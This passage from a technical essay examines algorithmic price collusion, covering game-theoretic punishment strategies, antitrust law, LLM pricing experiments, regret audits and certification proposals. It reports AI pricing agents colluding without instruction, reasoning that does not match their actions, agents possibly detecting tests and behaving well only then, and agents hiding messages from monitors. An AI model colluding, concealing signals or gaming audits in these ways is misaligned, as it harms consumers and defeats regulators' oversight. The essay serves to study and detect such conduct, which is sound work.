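Strategy-proofness covers one bidder at a time, so it does not stop bidders from helping each other. In the small second-price auction, A values the good at 3 and B values it at 2. B loses nothing by bidding 1 instead of 2, and this lowers A's payment from 2 to 1. If A gives B half of the unit it saves, A gains 1.5 and B gains 0.5, while the owner of the good receives 1 less. The proof of strategy-proofness is still correct, because A pays B outside the auction.

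The second-price rule even helps sustain this arrangement, because A keeps bidding 3 and so B cannot break the deal by taking the good for itself. Under the first-price rule, A would have to bid low to pay a low price. If bidders could bid in tenths and A bid 1, B could win with 1.1 and earn 0.9. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, report that antitrust practitioners often recommend sealed bids because a cartel member can then secretly break the agreement. That reasoning applies to a first-price auction but not to this second-price one.

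Bidders who meet every week don't need the payment. Each week, whichever of A and B has the lower value bids 1.

A proof that B's program always bids B's true value would rule this out. Programs that set prices in a shop are harder to judge, because a seller has no single "true" price to compare their prices with. Anyone who wants to prove that such programs don't collude first has to define collusion.

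### A pricing game that never ends

Two sellers each charge a High or a Low price in every round. The table shows what a seller earns in one round.

| | Rival charges High | Rival charges Low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges High | 4 | 0 |
| Seller charges Low | 6 | 2 |

In a single round, Low is a dominant strategy because it earns a seller 2 more than High, whatever the rival does. Both sellers therefore charge Low and earn 2 each, although they would earn 4 each if both charged High.

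Repetition changes this. Suppose the game has no last round, and each round of delay multiplies the value of a profit by d, as in the bargaining model. Both sellers use a strategy called permanent punishment: charge High until somebody charges Low, then charge Low forever. A seller that always charges High earns

4 + 4d + 4d² + … = 4/(1 − d)

A seller that undercuts its rival earns 6 once and 2 in every later round:

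6 + 2d + 2d² + … = 6 + 2d/(1 − d)

Undercutting doesn't pay if charging High is worth at least as much. Multiplying both amounts by 1 − d gives 4 ≥ 6 − 4d, so d must be at least 1/2. If d is 0.9, for example, charging High is worth 40 and undercutting is worth 24.

The threat is also credible, because once both sellers expect Low prices forever, neither can gain by charging High. The strategies therefore form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. If d is below 1/2, no threat can keep both prices High, because a seller can always secure 2 per round by charging Low, so no punishment can be harsher than permanent Low prices.

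High prices are also harder to sustain when sellers are slow to notice a price cut. If the rival needs two rounds to react, the undercutter earns 6 twice, so d² must be at least 1/2 and d at least 0.71. Software that continuously monitors competitors' prices removes this delay, making high prices easier to sustain. A known last round has the opposite effect. Both sellers charge Low in that round because nobody can punish them afterwards, so they have no reason to charge High in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

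For patient sellers, the claim "no equilibrium is collusive" is therefore false, and a rational verification tool would return two permanent punishers as a counterexample. It would do this for any pair of sellers in this market, even two that compete fiercely, because the claim is about the strategies they could use. The weaker claim that some equilibrium is competitive is true for every pair, because "both always charge Low" is also an equilibrium. Neither result distinguishes one pair of sellers from another, nor does an ATL proof that the two could keep prices High together.

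A useful claim has to be about the strategies actually deployed. If a and b are the programs that sellers A and B run, an analyst can check the formula

(A, a)(B, b) FG high

which is true if both prices eventually become High and stay there. But this formula expresses only one idea of what collusion is.

### Four candidate definitions

Idowu and colleagues define collusion in the usual general way, as a coordinated departure from rules or norms by several parties who want to gain at the expense of others. A computer cannot check this definition as it stands. Lawyers and economists use narrower definitions, and each leads to a different check.

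**An agreement or message.** Under this definition, the closest to competition law, sellers collude if they have reached an understanding about prices, whether by promise or in some other way. The evidence is in contracts, emails and message logs. Two shop owners collude if they agree by phone to install permanent punishment, but not if each installs it without contacting the other, even though the programs and prices are identical in both cases. Examining the code therefore cannot settle whether they colluded. A monitor that inspected every message between the two agents would still miss the phone call. It might also miss a hidden message, since the CMA notes that AI agents can learn to conceal information in an innocent-looking remark about the weather.

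**Prices or profits above the competitive level.** Economists measure this with the profit gain:

profit gain = (π − π_C) / (π_M − π_C)

Here π is the sellers' average profit, π_C is their profit in the competitive equilibrium, and π_M is what each would earn if they set prices together as a monopoly. In the pricing game, π_C is 2 and π_M is 4, so two sellers that earn 3 each have a profit gain of (3 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 0.5. An analyst who uses this definition has to choose a threshold and check that the profit gain stays below it.

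The two benchmarks in the formula are often unknown. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives an example with two sellers whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2. They charge about 0.50 and 0.55 in equilibrium, and about 0.60 and 0.66 if they collude. A regulator who sees only a price of 0.60 cannot tell whether the seller is colluding or has higher costs.

**A scheme of reward and punishment.** The economist Joseph Harrington defines collusion as sellers' use of strategies that keep prices up by rewarding a rival for keeping its price high and punishing it for cutting. To check one program, an analyst compares two runs that are identical until the rival keeps its price High in the first and cuts it to Low in the second. The program fails if it keeps charging High in the first run but charges Low in the second, so that the cut lowers the rival's later profits. This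 is a relational property, like truthfulness. If the program has little memory, a model checker can check every situation in which the rival might cut its price.

**Use of rivals' private data.** Here too the analyst compares two runs, which differ only in the rivals' confidential figures, such as unsold stock or planned prices. If the program always charges the same price in both runs, it doesn't use those figures. When several sellers use the same pricing service, the check has to cover the service as well as each seller's own program, and it may have to cover the training of the service's model. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech on criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, Daniel Glad points out that most AI providers train their models on users' inputs by default.

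### Four sellers and four verdicts

Four simple programs show how far these definitions disagree:

- Always Low.
- Always High.
- Permanent punishment.
- Tit-for-tat, which charges High in the first round and then copies the rival's previous price.

Nobody has agreed on anything, and the programs have access only to public prices. The table shows the long-run profit gain of each program on the left against each rival.

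| | Always Low | Always High | Permanent punishment | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Low | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always High | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Permanent punishment | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Always Low, the most competitive of the four programs, has the highest figure. Against always High it earns 6 per round, more than its share of a monopoly profit, because it takes all the customers. A test based on one seller's profits would therefore wrongly flag always Low as collusive. Averaging over both sellers gives a profit gain of 0.5 for this pair, which is less misleading but still treats successful undercutting as a sign of collusion. A test based on prices avoids the problem because always Low never charges a high price.

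The next table shows which programs count as collusive when each plays against a copy of itself and d is at least 1/2.

| | Agreement or message | High profits | Reward and punishment | Rivals' private data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Low | no | no | no | no |
| Always High | no | yes | no | no |
| Permanent punishment | no | yes | yes | no |
| Tit-for-tat | no | yes | yes | no |

Two always-High sellers charge the same high price as two permanent punishers, but only the punishers meet Harrington's definition. A seller that undercuts a permanent punisher loses by it, whereas any seller can undercut always High and earn 6 in every round. An owner who keeps running always High is therefore making a mistake that rivals will probably exploit.

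Tit-for-tat is the hardest case because it matches a rival's price cut within one round, as competitive shops also do. Its behaviour is suspicious because it charges High at all. It would earn 2 more in any round by charging Low, and it gives up this profit only as long as its rival also charges High.

Tit-for-tat's threat is also weaker in theory than the threat of permanent punishment. Suppose two tit-for-tat sellers are charging High, and one cuts its price once. If both follow the program, they take turns undercutting each other, and each earns 6 and 0 in alternate rounds. For d above 1/2, the seller about to punish would do better to forgive the cut. With d = 0.9, forgiving is worth 40 and punishing is worth about 31.6. Two copies of tit-for-tat are thus in Nash equilibrium but not subgame-perfect equilibrium. This might make the threat empty for human sellers, but a program carries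 it out unless its owner intervenes. A definition that counted only credible threats would therefore miss a scheme that works in practice.

All four programs pass the test for private data, although three of them can keep prices at the monopoly level. A seller could also fail the test while making the market more competitive, for example by obtaining a rival's planned prices to undercut them.

Hartline and colleagues argue that a seller should always be able to adopt a non-collusive strategy, whatever its rivals do. The profit test doesn't meet this requirement. Permanent punishment has a profit gain of 0 against always Low and 1 against always High, so nobody could certify the program without knowing its rivals. The tests for punishment and private data do meet it, because they depend only on one seller's program. Hartline and colleagues propose another such definition, based on the seller's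 regret. They also require that a definition allow sellers to respond to shared information. Hotels in a business district all know that demand is higher during the week, so they may raise their prices on the same days without colluding.

### Competition law in late 2026

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central US law against price-fixing, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (29 July 2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, restated that plaintiffs must show an agreement, which it also called a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Plaintiffs may rely on circumstantial evidence, but parallel behaviour alone is not enough, because competitors may act alike for independent reasons. They also need "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire or conduct that would be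 irrational in a competitive market.

The case is about hotel rooms at casinos in Atlantic City. According to the complaint, the hotels continuously sent their current, non-public prices and occupancy figures to a pricing program called Rainmaker. The program processed each hotel's data along with its competitors' and recommended room rates several times a day. The hotels could override the recommendations but accepted 90% of them, and the supplier scored each hotel on how often it overrode them. The hotels allegedly rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25% more. Casino hotels normally have good reason to fill their rooms at low prices, because guests also spend money on gambling.

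The lower court had dismissed the complaint. Lawyers compare such a case to a wheel, with the software supplier as the hub and the hotels as the spokes. An illegal price-fixing agreement among competitors also needs a rim, an agreement among the hotels themselves, and the lower court found none. The Third Circuit reversed the dismissal. At this stage a court assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so nobody has yet proved that the hotels colluded.

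By contrast, the Ninth Circuit, the only earlier appeals court to consider the issue, upheld the dismissal of such a claim, according to Covington's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026). In April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review that decision. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees a consensus emerging that these claims can survive if plaintiffs allege that competitors' confidential data was pooled, and otherwise fail. The private-data definition is thus gaining practical importance in US courts, but as evidence of an agreement rather than as an offence in itself.

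The Justice Department takes a similar view. In the May 2026 speech, Glad said these cases depend on the rim, whether the hub is a spreadsheet or a large language model. The analysis begins when two competitors feed confidential data into the same model, each knowing that its data will shape the other's prices. Intent, in Glad's view, depends on what people knew when they chose to contribute to a system and rely on it. In September, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), Glad advised companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go. Glad also cautioned that the Atlantic City decision came early in a civil case, whereas prosecutors must prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

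A November 2025 settlement shows what a checkable rule might look like. RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, agreed to use only rental data at least twelve months old and not to report rental prices for any area smaller than a state. Engineers could test a program against both conditions. Neither condition limits the rents landlords charge, and neither would affect tit-for-tat sellers that watch each other's advertised prices.

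California has gone somewhat further. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025) defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method used by two or more persons that uses competitor data to influence a price or another commercial term. It forbids two things:

- using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade;
- using or distributing it while coercing somebody else to adopt the price it recommends.

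The definition covers both public and private data. If two shops run the same tit-for-tat program, it appears to be a common pricing algorithm, but running it is unlawful only if the shops have also conspired or one has coerced somebody. Lawmakers dropped an earlier draft's ban on algorithms that rely on competitors' non-public data (Morgan Lewis, *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard*, 2025). The law also makes it easier to start a case, because a complaint no longer has to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. It took effect on 1 January 2026. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for companies to $6 million (Alston & Bird, 2025).

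Other states' laws may face constitutional challenges. In New York, a federal court blocked part of a law on algorithmic rent-setting, according to PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026).

EU law also requires some contact between competitors, but not a full agreement, because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Goodwin's *Algorithmic Pricing and AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* (2026) describes the Eturas case, in which a Lithuanian booking platform sent travel agencies a message about a cap on discounts. Authorities could presume that an agency had taken part if it knew of the system, tacitly accepted it and did not publicly distance itself. The agency then had to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that it had systematically departed from the cap.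 Goodwin concludes that Article 101 doesn't reach programs that arrive at high prices independently, without any human agreement or awareness.

UK law contains a similar prohibition. In a 2016 case, two sellers of posters on Amazon agreed not to undercut each other and set their software to undercut everyone else. The agreement made this illegal, and emails in which the sellers complained about malfunctioning software helped prove that they had agreed. The CMA also describes a "predictable agent" scenario, similar to permanent punishment, in which algorithms follow a price leader and punish departures without human communication. The prohibition applies only if this amounts to an agreement or concerted practice. But the CMA can also open a market investigation, which may allow it to remedy the effects of coordination without establishing that the businesses reached any understanding.

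### Whether software should face a stricter rule

Two neighbouring petrol stations can keep prices high by watching each other's signs, and this is generally legal if they never discuss it. In a 1993 decision that Hartline and colleagues quote, the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". The same tolerance would apply to two programs that do this.

Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, argue that the law's tolerance of tacit collusion should not extend to AI agents. The law tolerates it, they say, because it is difficult and unstable among people, not because it is harmless. A pricing game with only one high price hides part of that difficulty, since real sellers have to settle on one of many high prices without discussing it. If AI agents can do this reliably, the reason for tolerance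 disappears. People also tend to leave evidence, because managers explain their decisions in meetings and emails, whereas an AI agent may produce the same prices without any readable sign of a plan. Riemer and colleagues would therefore presume that reasoning agents collude, and require firms to show otherwise by testing the agents' behaviour.

Riemer and colleagues also consider objections to their proposal. Economists and lawyers may object that a program that observes the market and responds sensibly does what a human manager may lawfully do, so a stricter rule for software could distort competition. Much of the evidence also comes from simplified markets, and agents may behave differently where demand shifts and new competitors appear. Courts have adapted to new kinds of evidence before and may do so again, perhaps by judging outcomes instead of intent. Riemer and colleagues reply that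 many markets have high prices for reasons unrelated to collusion, so a regulator who judges by outcomes alone will either miss real collusion or punish lawful conduct.

Judges' stated reasons for their tolerance partly support Riemer and colleagues. In a 1988 case that Hartline and colleagues cite, Judge Breyer wrote that such pricing is not desirable, but that courts can hardly order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. When a program sets the prices, however, a court can order the firm to change the program. Harrington proposed banning pricing algorithms that have certain properties, on the related ground that people can inspect an algorithm in ways they cannot inspect a mind.

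The hard part is deciding which property to ban. In the pricing game, a court could forbid programs from reacting to a rival's past prices, which would make permanent punishment and tit-for-tat illegal. Always High would remain legal, but it would no longer make sense, because Low earns 2 more in every round against any rival that cannot react. The only equilibrium left would be for both sellers to charge Low.

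In a real market, the same ban would do damage, because a shop that could not respond to competitors' prices would keep charging too much after a rival found a cheaper supplier, and it could not offer to match a lower price. A narrower rule would forbid only responses that make sense solely as part of a scheme to keep prices up. To apply it, a regulator would need to know what the seller could have earned at other prices, which depends on the seller's costs and customers. British-style market investigations avoid some of this difficulty because they can change how a market works without finding anybody guilty. But they come after the harm has begun, and they don't give the owner of a pricing program a way to show in advance that the program is safe.

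## Testing sellers' algorithms for collusion

A test for collusion is worth building only if pricing programs raise prices without being instructed to. Experiments show that some do, although the results depend heavily on the program, its rivals and the information it receives.

### From Q-learning to language models

The early evidence of collusion came from Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run profit from each price. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues let two Q-learning sellers compete in a simulated market. Prices settled above the competitive level, and the programs learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price (recounted in Lee, 2026, *Who Leads and Who Collects*). Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz found that Q-learning bidders also collude in first-price auctions.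 Critics replied that such programs may have tried too few other prices to learn that undercutting is profitable.

Some evidence also comes from real markets. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

Q-learning needs long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit it. Language models don't need this training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw all past prices and its own sales. The instructions told each agent to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion or that its rival was a program. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level.

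Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices and profits. When the instructions repeated that long-run profit was the goal, profits came close to the monopoly level. When they instead mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues also rewound some runs and replaced an agent's notes with notes that advised avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more, so trying to avoid price wars was probably part of the cause of the high prices. The main result held in a later check with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, and the researchers found similar behaviour in first-price auctions.

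### Telling agents not to collude

Riemer and colleagues, in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, used a similar market with two sellers, each paying 1 dollar per unit. The competitive price is 1.473 dollars and the monopoly price is 1.925. Most of their experiments used a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1, with 20 runs of 300 rounds for each set of instructions. Prices started within 5 cents of the competitive price, so the experiment tested whether they would stay there.

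Agents instructed only to maximize profit charged an average price of 1.669 and each earned 27.36 per round. Each would earn 22.30 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly pricing, so the profit gain is (27.36 − 22.30)/(33.75 − 22.30) = 0.44.

| Model | Instructions | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small DeepSeek model | maximize profit | 1.669 | 0.44 |
| Small DeepSeek model | maximize profit, avoid collusion | 1.900 | 0.19 |
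| Small DeepSeek model | the same, with an explanation of cartels | 2.068 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | maximize profit | 1.554 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | maximize profit, avoid collusion | 1.474 | 0.00 |

Telling the small model not to collude made customers pay more, and the sellers earned less because they priced badly. A regulator who looked only at profits would have concluded that the instruction worked. The same instruction did work with GPT-5.4, and prices fell to the competitive level. The small model's written reasoning did not track how collusively it priced.

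Other measures had little effect on the small model. Telling it that the government was monitoring its behaviour reduced the profit gain to 0.28, and adding an agent that could impose fines reduced it only to 0.39. The margins of error are wide enough that both reductions may be due to chance.

### Different models and different information

Competing firms may use different models. Lee put four sellers in one market and used the cheapest model from each of four companies, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Each row of the table covers 20 runs of 200 rounds.

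| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

Half of the DeepSeek runs and half of the runs with one seller of each kind ended near the competitive profit. In 14 of GPT-5 nano's 20 runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers bought nothing, so its negative figure is not a sign of competition.

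Mixing models does not reliably prevent high prices, since the market with two Gemini and two Claude sellers had the highest profit gain. Other differences between sellers may matter more. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that agents collude less when some are more patient than others.

The same kind of model can also behave differently depending on how a firm connects it to the market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied two sellers of identical goods, where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round kept prices high. Other agents saw only summaries of their own results and, every 25 or 50 rounds, chose the probabilities with which the software would charge each price. Their prices fell close to cost. In further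 experiments with differentiated goods, hiding the rival's price or summarizing the history lowered prices much more than switching from single prices to probabilities, which suggests that the difference came mainly from the information the agents saw.

In the market with identical goods, Bichler and colleagues also tested seven conventional learning algorithms, not including Q-learning. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 possible pairings ended near the competitive price. The researchers conclude that an auditor has to examine more than the model and its prompt. An auditor could, for example, ignore both and look at what the seller did in the market.

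### Regret as a measure of collusion

In Lee's market, a seller that charges the monopoly price alongside three others earns 0.20 per round. It could earn 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50 while the others kept theirs. A competitive seller would not keep forgoing that profit. Hartline and colleagues use this idea in a test based on regret, the extra profit a seller would have made from better prices, given what its rivals charged.

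Let pₜ be the price the seller charged in round t, and let uₜ(q) be the profit it would have made in that round at price q, with its rivals' prices unchanged. Over T rounds, there are two ways to measure regret:

best-in-hindsight regret = max over q of (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(q) − uₜ(pₜ)]

calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

Best-in-hindsight regret compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price in every round. Calibrated regret compares it with the profit under the best replacement rule σ, which maps each price the seller charged to a price it could have charged instead. For example, σ might replace every 10 with 9 and leave every 8 unchanged. Hartline and colleagues count a seller as non-collusive if its calibrated regret approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

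In the pricing game from the previous section, two sellers that always charge High earn 4 each. Either could have earned 6 by charging Low, so each has a regret of 2 per round. Two sellers that always charge Low earn 2 each, and either would have earned 0 by charging High, so they have no regret. Since High always earns 2 less than Low, a seller's regret per round is twice the share of rounds in which it charges High, under either definition.

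Two permanent punishers charge High in every round, so their regret is also 2. Yet with a discount factor of 0.9, neither would gain by undercutting, because the rival would retaliate. The audit still fails them because it holds the rival's prices fixed, which leaves out retaliation. Another measure, policy regret, accounts for rivals' reactions, but Hartline and colleagues reject it for this purpose because programs that minimize it can settle on collusive prices.

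A seller that charges High by mistake also fails the test, even if it is not colluding. Hartline and colleagues accept this, arguing that good pricing algorithms are readily available and a firm has little legitimate reason to use a bad one.

Best-in-hindsight regret and calibrated regret can differ when a seller has several prices and useful information. In one of Hartline and colleagues' examples, each buyer's values for two sellers' goods are random numbers between 0 and 1. Seller 1 has a cost of 0.1 and can recognize buyers who value both goods at no more than 0.5. It charges them 0.30 and everybody else 0.66, while seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 then earns about 0.178 per buyer. No single price would have earned it more than about 0.177, so it has no best-in-hindsight regret. But it would have earned about 0.191 if it had charged 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66. Calibrated regret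 includes this loss, while still allowing the seller to charge different buyers different prices.

### What the auditor needs

The auditor doesn't need the program's code or any information about its rivals. For each round, the seller submits a log of:

- the probabilities with which its program would charge each price
- the price it actually charged
- the quantity it sold

The log doesn't show how much the seller would have sold at other prices. The auditor estimates this by dividing each observed quantity by the probability that the program chose that price. Suppose the program charges Low at random in one round out of ten and sells 3 units each time it does. The auditor counts 3/0.1 = 30 units for Low in those rounds and 0 in the others, which gives the correct average of 3.

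This works only if the program charges each possible price at least occasionally. Most programs do not, but their owners can add a small chance of picking a price at random. In the pricing game, an always-Low seller that charges High in 1% of rounds has a regret of 0.02, so the pass mark has to allow for such experiments. The experiments can also disrupt collusion. If two permanent punishers each charge Low at random in 1% of rounds, one of them will do so after about 50 rounds on average, and both then charge Low for good except in later experiments. Collusion that relies on more forgiving punishment could survive this.

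Profit depends on the seller's cost, which the auditor may not know. The auditor therefore computes the regret for each cost in a plausible range and uses the lowest result. The method assumes that the cost stays constant.

This gives the seller the benefit of the doubt, sometimes too much. Suppose High in the pricing game means a price of 4 and Low a price of 2, and the sellers have no costs. Each sells 1 unit if they charge the same price, while a seller that undercuts its rival sells 3. These figures produce the game's profits of 4, 6, 2 and 0. Now suppose the auditor thinks the cost could be 1 per unit. At that cost, a seller in a High–High market would earn 4 − 1 = 3 by charging High and 3 × (2 − 1) = 3 by charging Low. Its regret would be 0 instead of 2, so it would pass.

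**The number of rounds.** The auditor sets a target regret r and adds a margin of error to the estimated regret. The seller passes if the total is at most 2r. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most r will very probably pass, and one whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost will very probably fail. The number of rounds that guarantees this is

2 ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/m + 1)²

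where k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest price, m is the lowest probability with which the program charges any price, and α is the accepted chance of a wrong result.

Suppose the highest price is 1, the target regret is 0.05, the accepted chance of error is 5%, and the program picks a price at random in 2% of rounds. With two possible prices, m is 0.01 and the formula gives about 166 million rounds. With ten, m is 0.002 and the formula gives about 167 billion. A program that set one price per second would need about five years in the first case and more than 5,000 in the second. Even if the formula is overcautious, no seller can pass with fewer than a quarter of these rounds while m stays at these values, because the margin of error alone would exceed the pass mark.

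### The 2025 refinement

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, strengthen the case for calibrated regret. The earlier example depended on one seller's private information about buyers, but they prove that best-in-hindsight regret can miss high prices even when neither seller has any. In the market they construct, one seller uses a common type of learning algorithm that favours whichever price has earned most so far. The other seller can steer this algorithm into charging too much for a substantial share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than they would in competition, and each seller's best-in-hindsight regret approaches zero.

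This cannot happen if both sellers' calibrated regret approaches zero. Their prices then approach a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of prices in which no seller could gain by replacing any of its prices with another. In the pricing game, the only correlated equilibrium is for both sellers to charge Low. In the market with identical goods that Bichler and colleagues studied, each firm's profit in a correlated equilibrium is at most the margin from a single price step.

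The guarantee requires every seller to be audited and pass. A seller with almost no calibrated regret can still end up in a market with high prices if a rival manipulates it. The rival would have high regret and fail its own audit.

**Pessimistic regret.** The refinement also drops the requirement that a program sometimes charge every price. A shop may never charge 3.00, for example, because it prefers 2.99. For prices that the program never charges in a round, the auditor assumes the highest demand consistent with the data. Demand doesn't rise with price, so the shop would have sold no more at 3.00 than at 2.99 and earned at most one cent more per unit. The auditor adds this amount to the regret, and the shop can still pass.

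Hartline and colleagues call the result pessimistic regret. They prove that no other audit could pass more sellers while still reliably failing those whose calibrated regret stays high. Sellers may also need fewer rounds, because m now covers only the prices the program uses. With ten possible prices, a program that charges each price it uses at least 5% of the time needs about 293 million rounds instead of 167 billion. If the program's probabilities change slowly enough, the auditor can estimate them from the prices charged, so the seller doesn't have to reveal them.

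Larger gaps are a bigger problem. An always-Low seller in the pricing game sells 1 unit at a price of 2 and never tries 4. The auditor must allow that it might also have sold 1 unit at 4, so its pessimistic regret is 2. The most competitive program in the game therefore fails the audit unless it sometimes tries the high price.

Hartline and colleagues also show in a simulation that a seller can charge collusive prices and still pass by appearing to have higher costs. They ran 100 simulations of a million rounds each, with two Q-learning sellers whose costs were 0.1 and 0.2. The sellers usually ended at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive equilibrium. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a pass mark of 0.006, seller 1 would fail if the auditor knew its cost but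 pass if the auditor considered a cost of 0.3 possible.

Nobody had given the program a false cost, but its prices happened to look like those of a competitive seller with higher costs. The paper suggests investigating what costs are reasonable in the market. A regulator could also require third-party pricing software to record the cost each user enters.

### Certifying behaviour before deployment

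The regret audit begins only after a program is in use. The tests that Riemer and colleagues propose would take place before an agent sets any real prices. The researchers don't design a complete certification, but they set out four principles:

- **Secret tests.** The test markets must not appear on the public internet, and testers must change them often, so that developers cannot train a model to pass them.
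- **Results rather than reasons.** Testers measure the agent's prices and profit gain, not its stated intentions. A low profit gain is not enough, because the agent must also price close to the competitive equilibrium. This would exclude GPT-5 nano in Lee's market.
- **Varied rivals.** The agent has to face copies of itself as well as programs already known to be collusive or competitive.
- **A fixed configuration.** The certificate covers one prompt template. Further training, additional system prompts or changes to the model's internal computations make it void.

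A certificate could cover a model for a single product, region and price scale, or for many uses. Riemer and colleagues see some hope for broad certificates. They lowered the small model's average price to 1.494 and its profit gain to 0.01 by adjusting its internal computations, and similar adjustments worked on most of the other models they tried. But a firm might remove such an adjustment as easily as a developer adds it, so Riemer and colleagues would require certified adjustments to be hard to reverse.

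An agent might also detect the test and compete only while it lasts. Software in Volkswagen's cars similarly reduced pollution only under emissions-test conditions. Riemer and colleagues suggest examining the model's internal activity for signs that it has detected a test, because its written reasoning may not reveal this.

Riemer and colleagues address the objection that simplified markets reveal little about real ones. They argue that nobody can measure collusion precisely in a real market, because its demand is unknown, and that real markets have features that make collusion easier, such as predictable seasons and a stable set of competitors. They also randomly varied demand by up to 50%, and the profit gain stayed between 0.45 and 0.48.

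This addresses the concern about changing demand better than the concern about who competes. The small model's profit gain fell from 0.44 to 0.15 when Riemer and colleagues added a third seller, and it was close to zero in Lee's market with four different models. Real markets may have more sellers and more varied software than these experiments. The test markets would have to reflect this, or agents that would be harmless in practice could fail the tests.

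Critics may also argue that technical safeguards and market pressure will solve the problem without certification. Riemer and colleagues reply that their agents colluded despite random noise and explicit instructions, and that firms have a strong incentive to choose software that raises profits. Instructions did fail to stop the small model from colluding, but GPT-5.4 priced competitively once its instructions forbade collusion. A certified prompt might be enough for a model like GPT-5.4, though somebody would still have to test the model with that prompt, since the same instructions raised the small model's prices.

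### Comparing the two approaches

| | Regret audit | Behavioural certification |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | during use | before use |
| Evidence | one seller's real prices, price probabilities and sales | prices and profits in simulated markets |
| Main assumptions | the seller's cost is constant and within a known range, and demand doesn't rise with price | test markets resemble real ones, and the agent behaves the same way in both |
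| How a collusive seller could pass | its prices fit a higher cost | it recognizes the test, or colludes only in situations the test leaves out |
| How a harmless seller could fail | it experiments too little, has too little data or prices badly | it prices badly in an unfamiliar market, or colludes only with rivals it would never meet |

The two methods also reject different programs. Suppose a tit-for-tat seller adds the random experiments that the audit requires and charges each price at random in 1% of rounds. If its only rival always charges Low, it charges High in about 1% of rounds, has a regret of about 0.02, and passes the audit. If its rival is a copy of itself, each experiment sets off a chain of copied prices. In the long run, both sellers charge High about half the time, with a regret of about 1 and a profit gain of 0.5. The audit would reject the program only in a market like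 the second. A certification that included copies of the program would reject it for both markets, even though it does no harm in the first.

Suppose a program charges Low unless its rival's price ends in 7, in which case it charges High. Testers who never try such a price would certify it. If a rival in the real market discovered the signal and used it regularly, the program would repeatedly charge High, and an audit of its regret would detect this. But detection would take many rounds, during which customers would be paying the high price. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) argues that neither tests of a single seller's price level nor audits of its regret can detect all forms of coordination, so some may escape both methods.

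## Whether a deployed agent could be certified

Regret audits and behavioural tests rest on a limited number of rounds. A proof does not have this limit, but to conclude from one that a deployed agent bids truthfully or does not collude, one needs five premises:

1. The verified model matches the agent that runs.
2. The model's assumptions cover the other agents and the market.
3. The formula captures what people care about.
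4. A computer can complete the check.
5. The certificate still holds after updates and among new rivals.

If one of them is false, the proof may still be correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow.

### The agent and its model

For a small rule-based bidder, such as a list of bids for the small auction, the model can be the program itself. Most possible errors are then outside the program. If the owner enters a value of 200, meaning euros, and the auction reads bids in cents, the agent bids 2 euros even if the proof is correct. Including the conversion in the verified program prevents this error, and is practical while the program is short.

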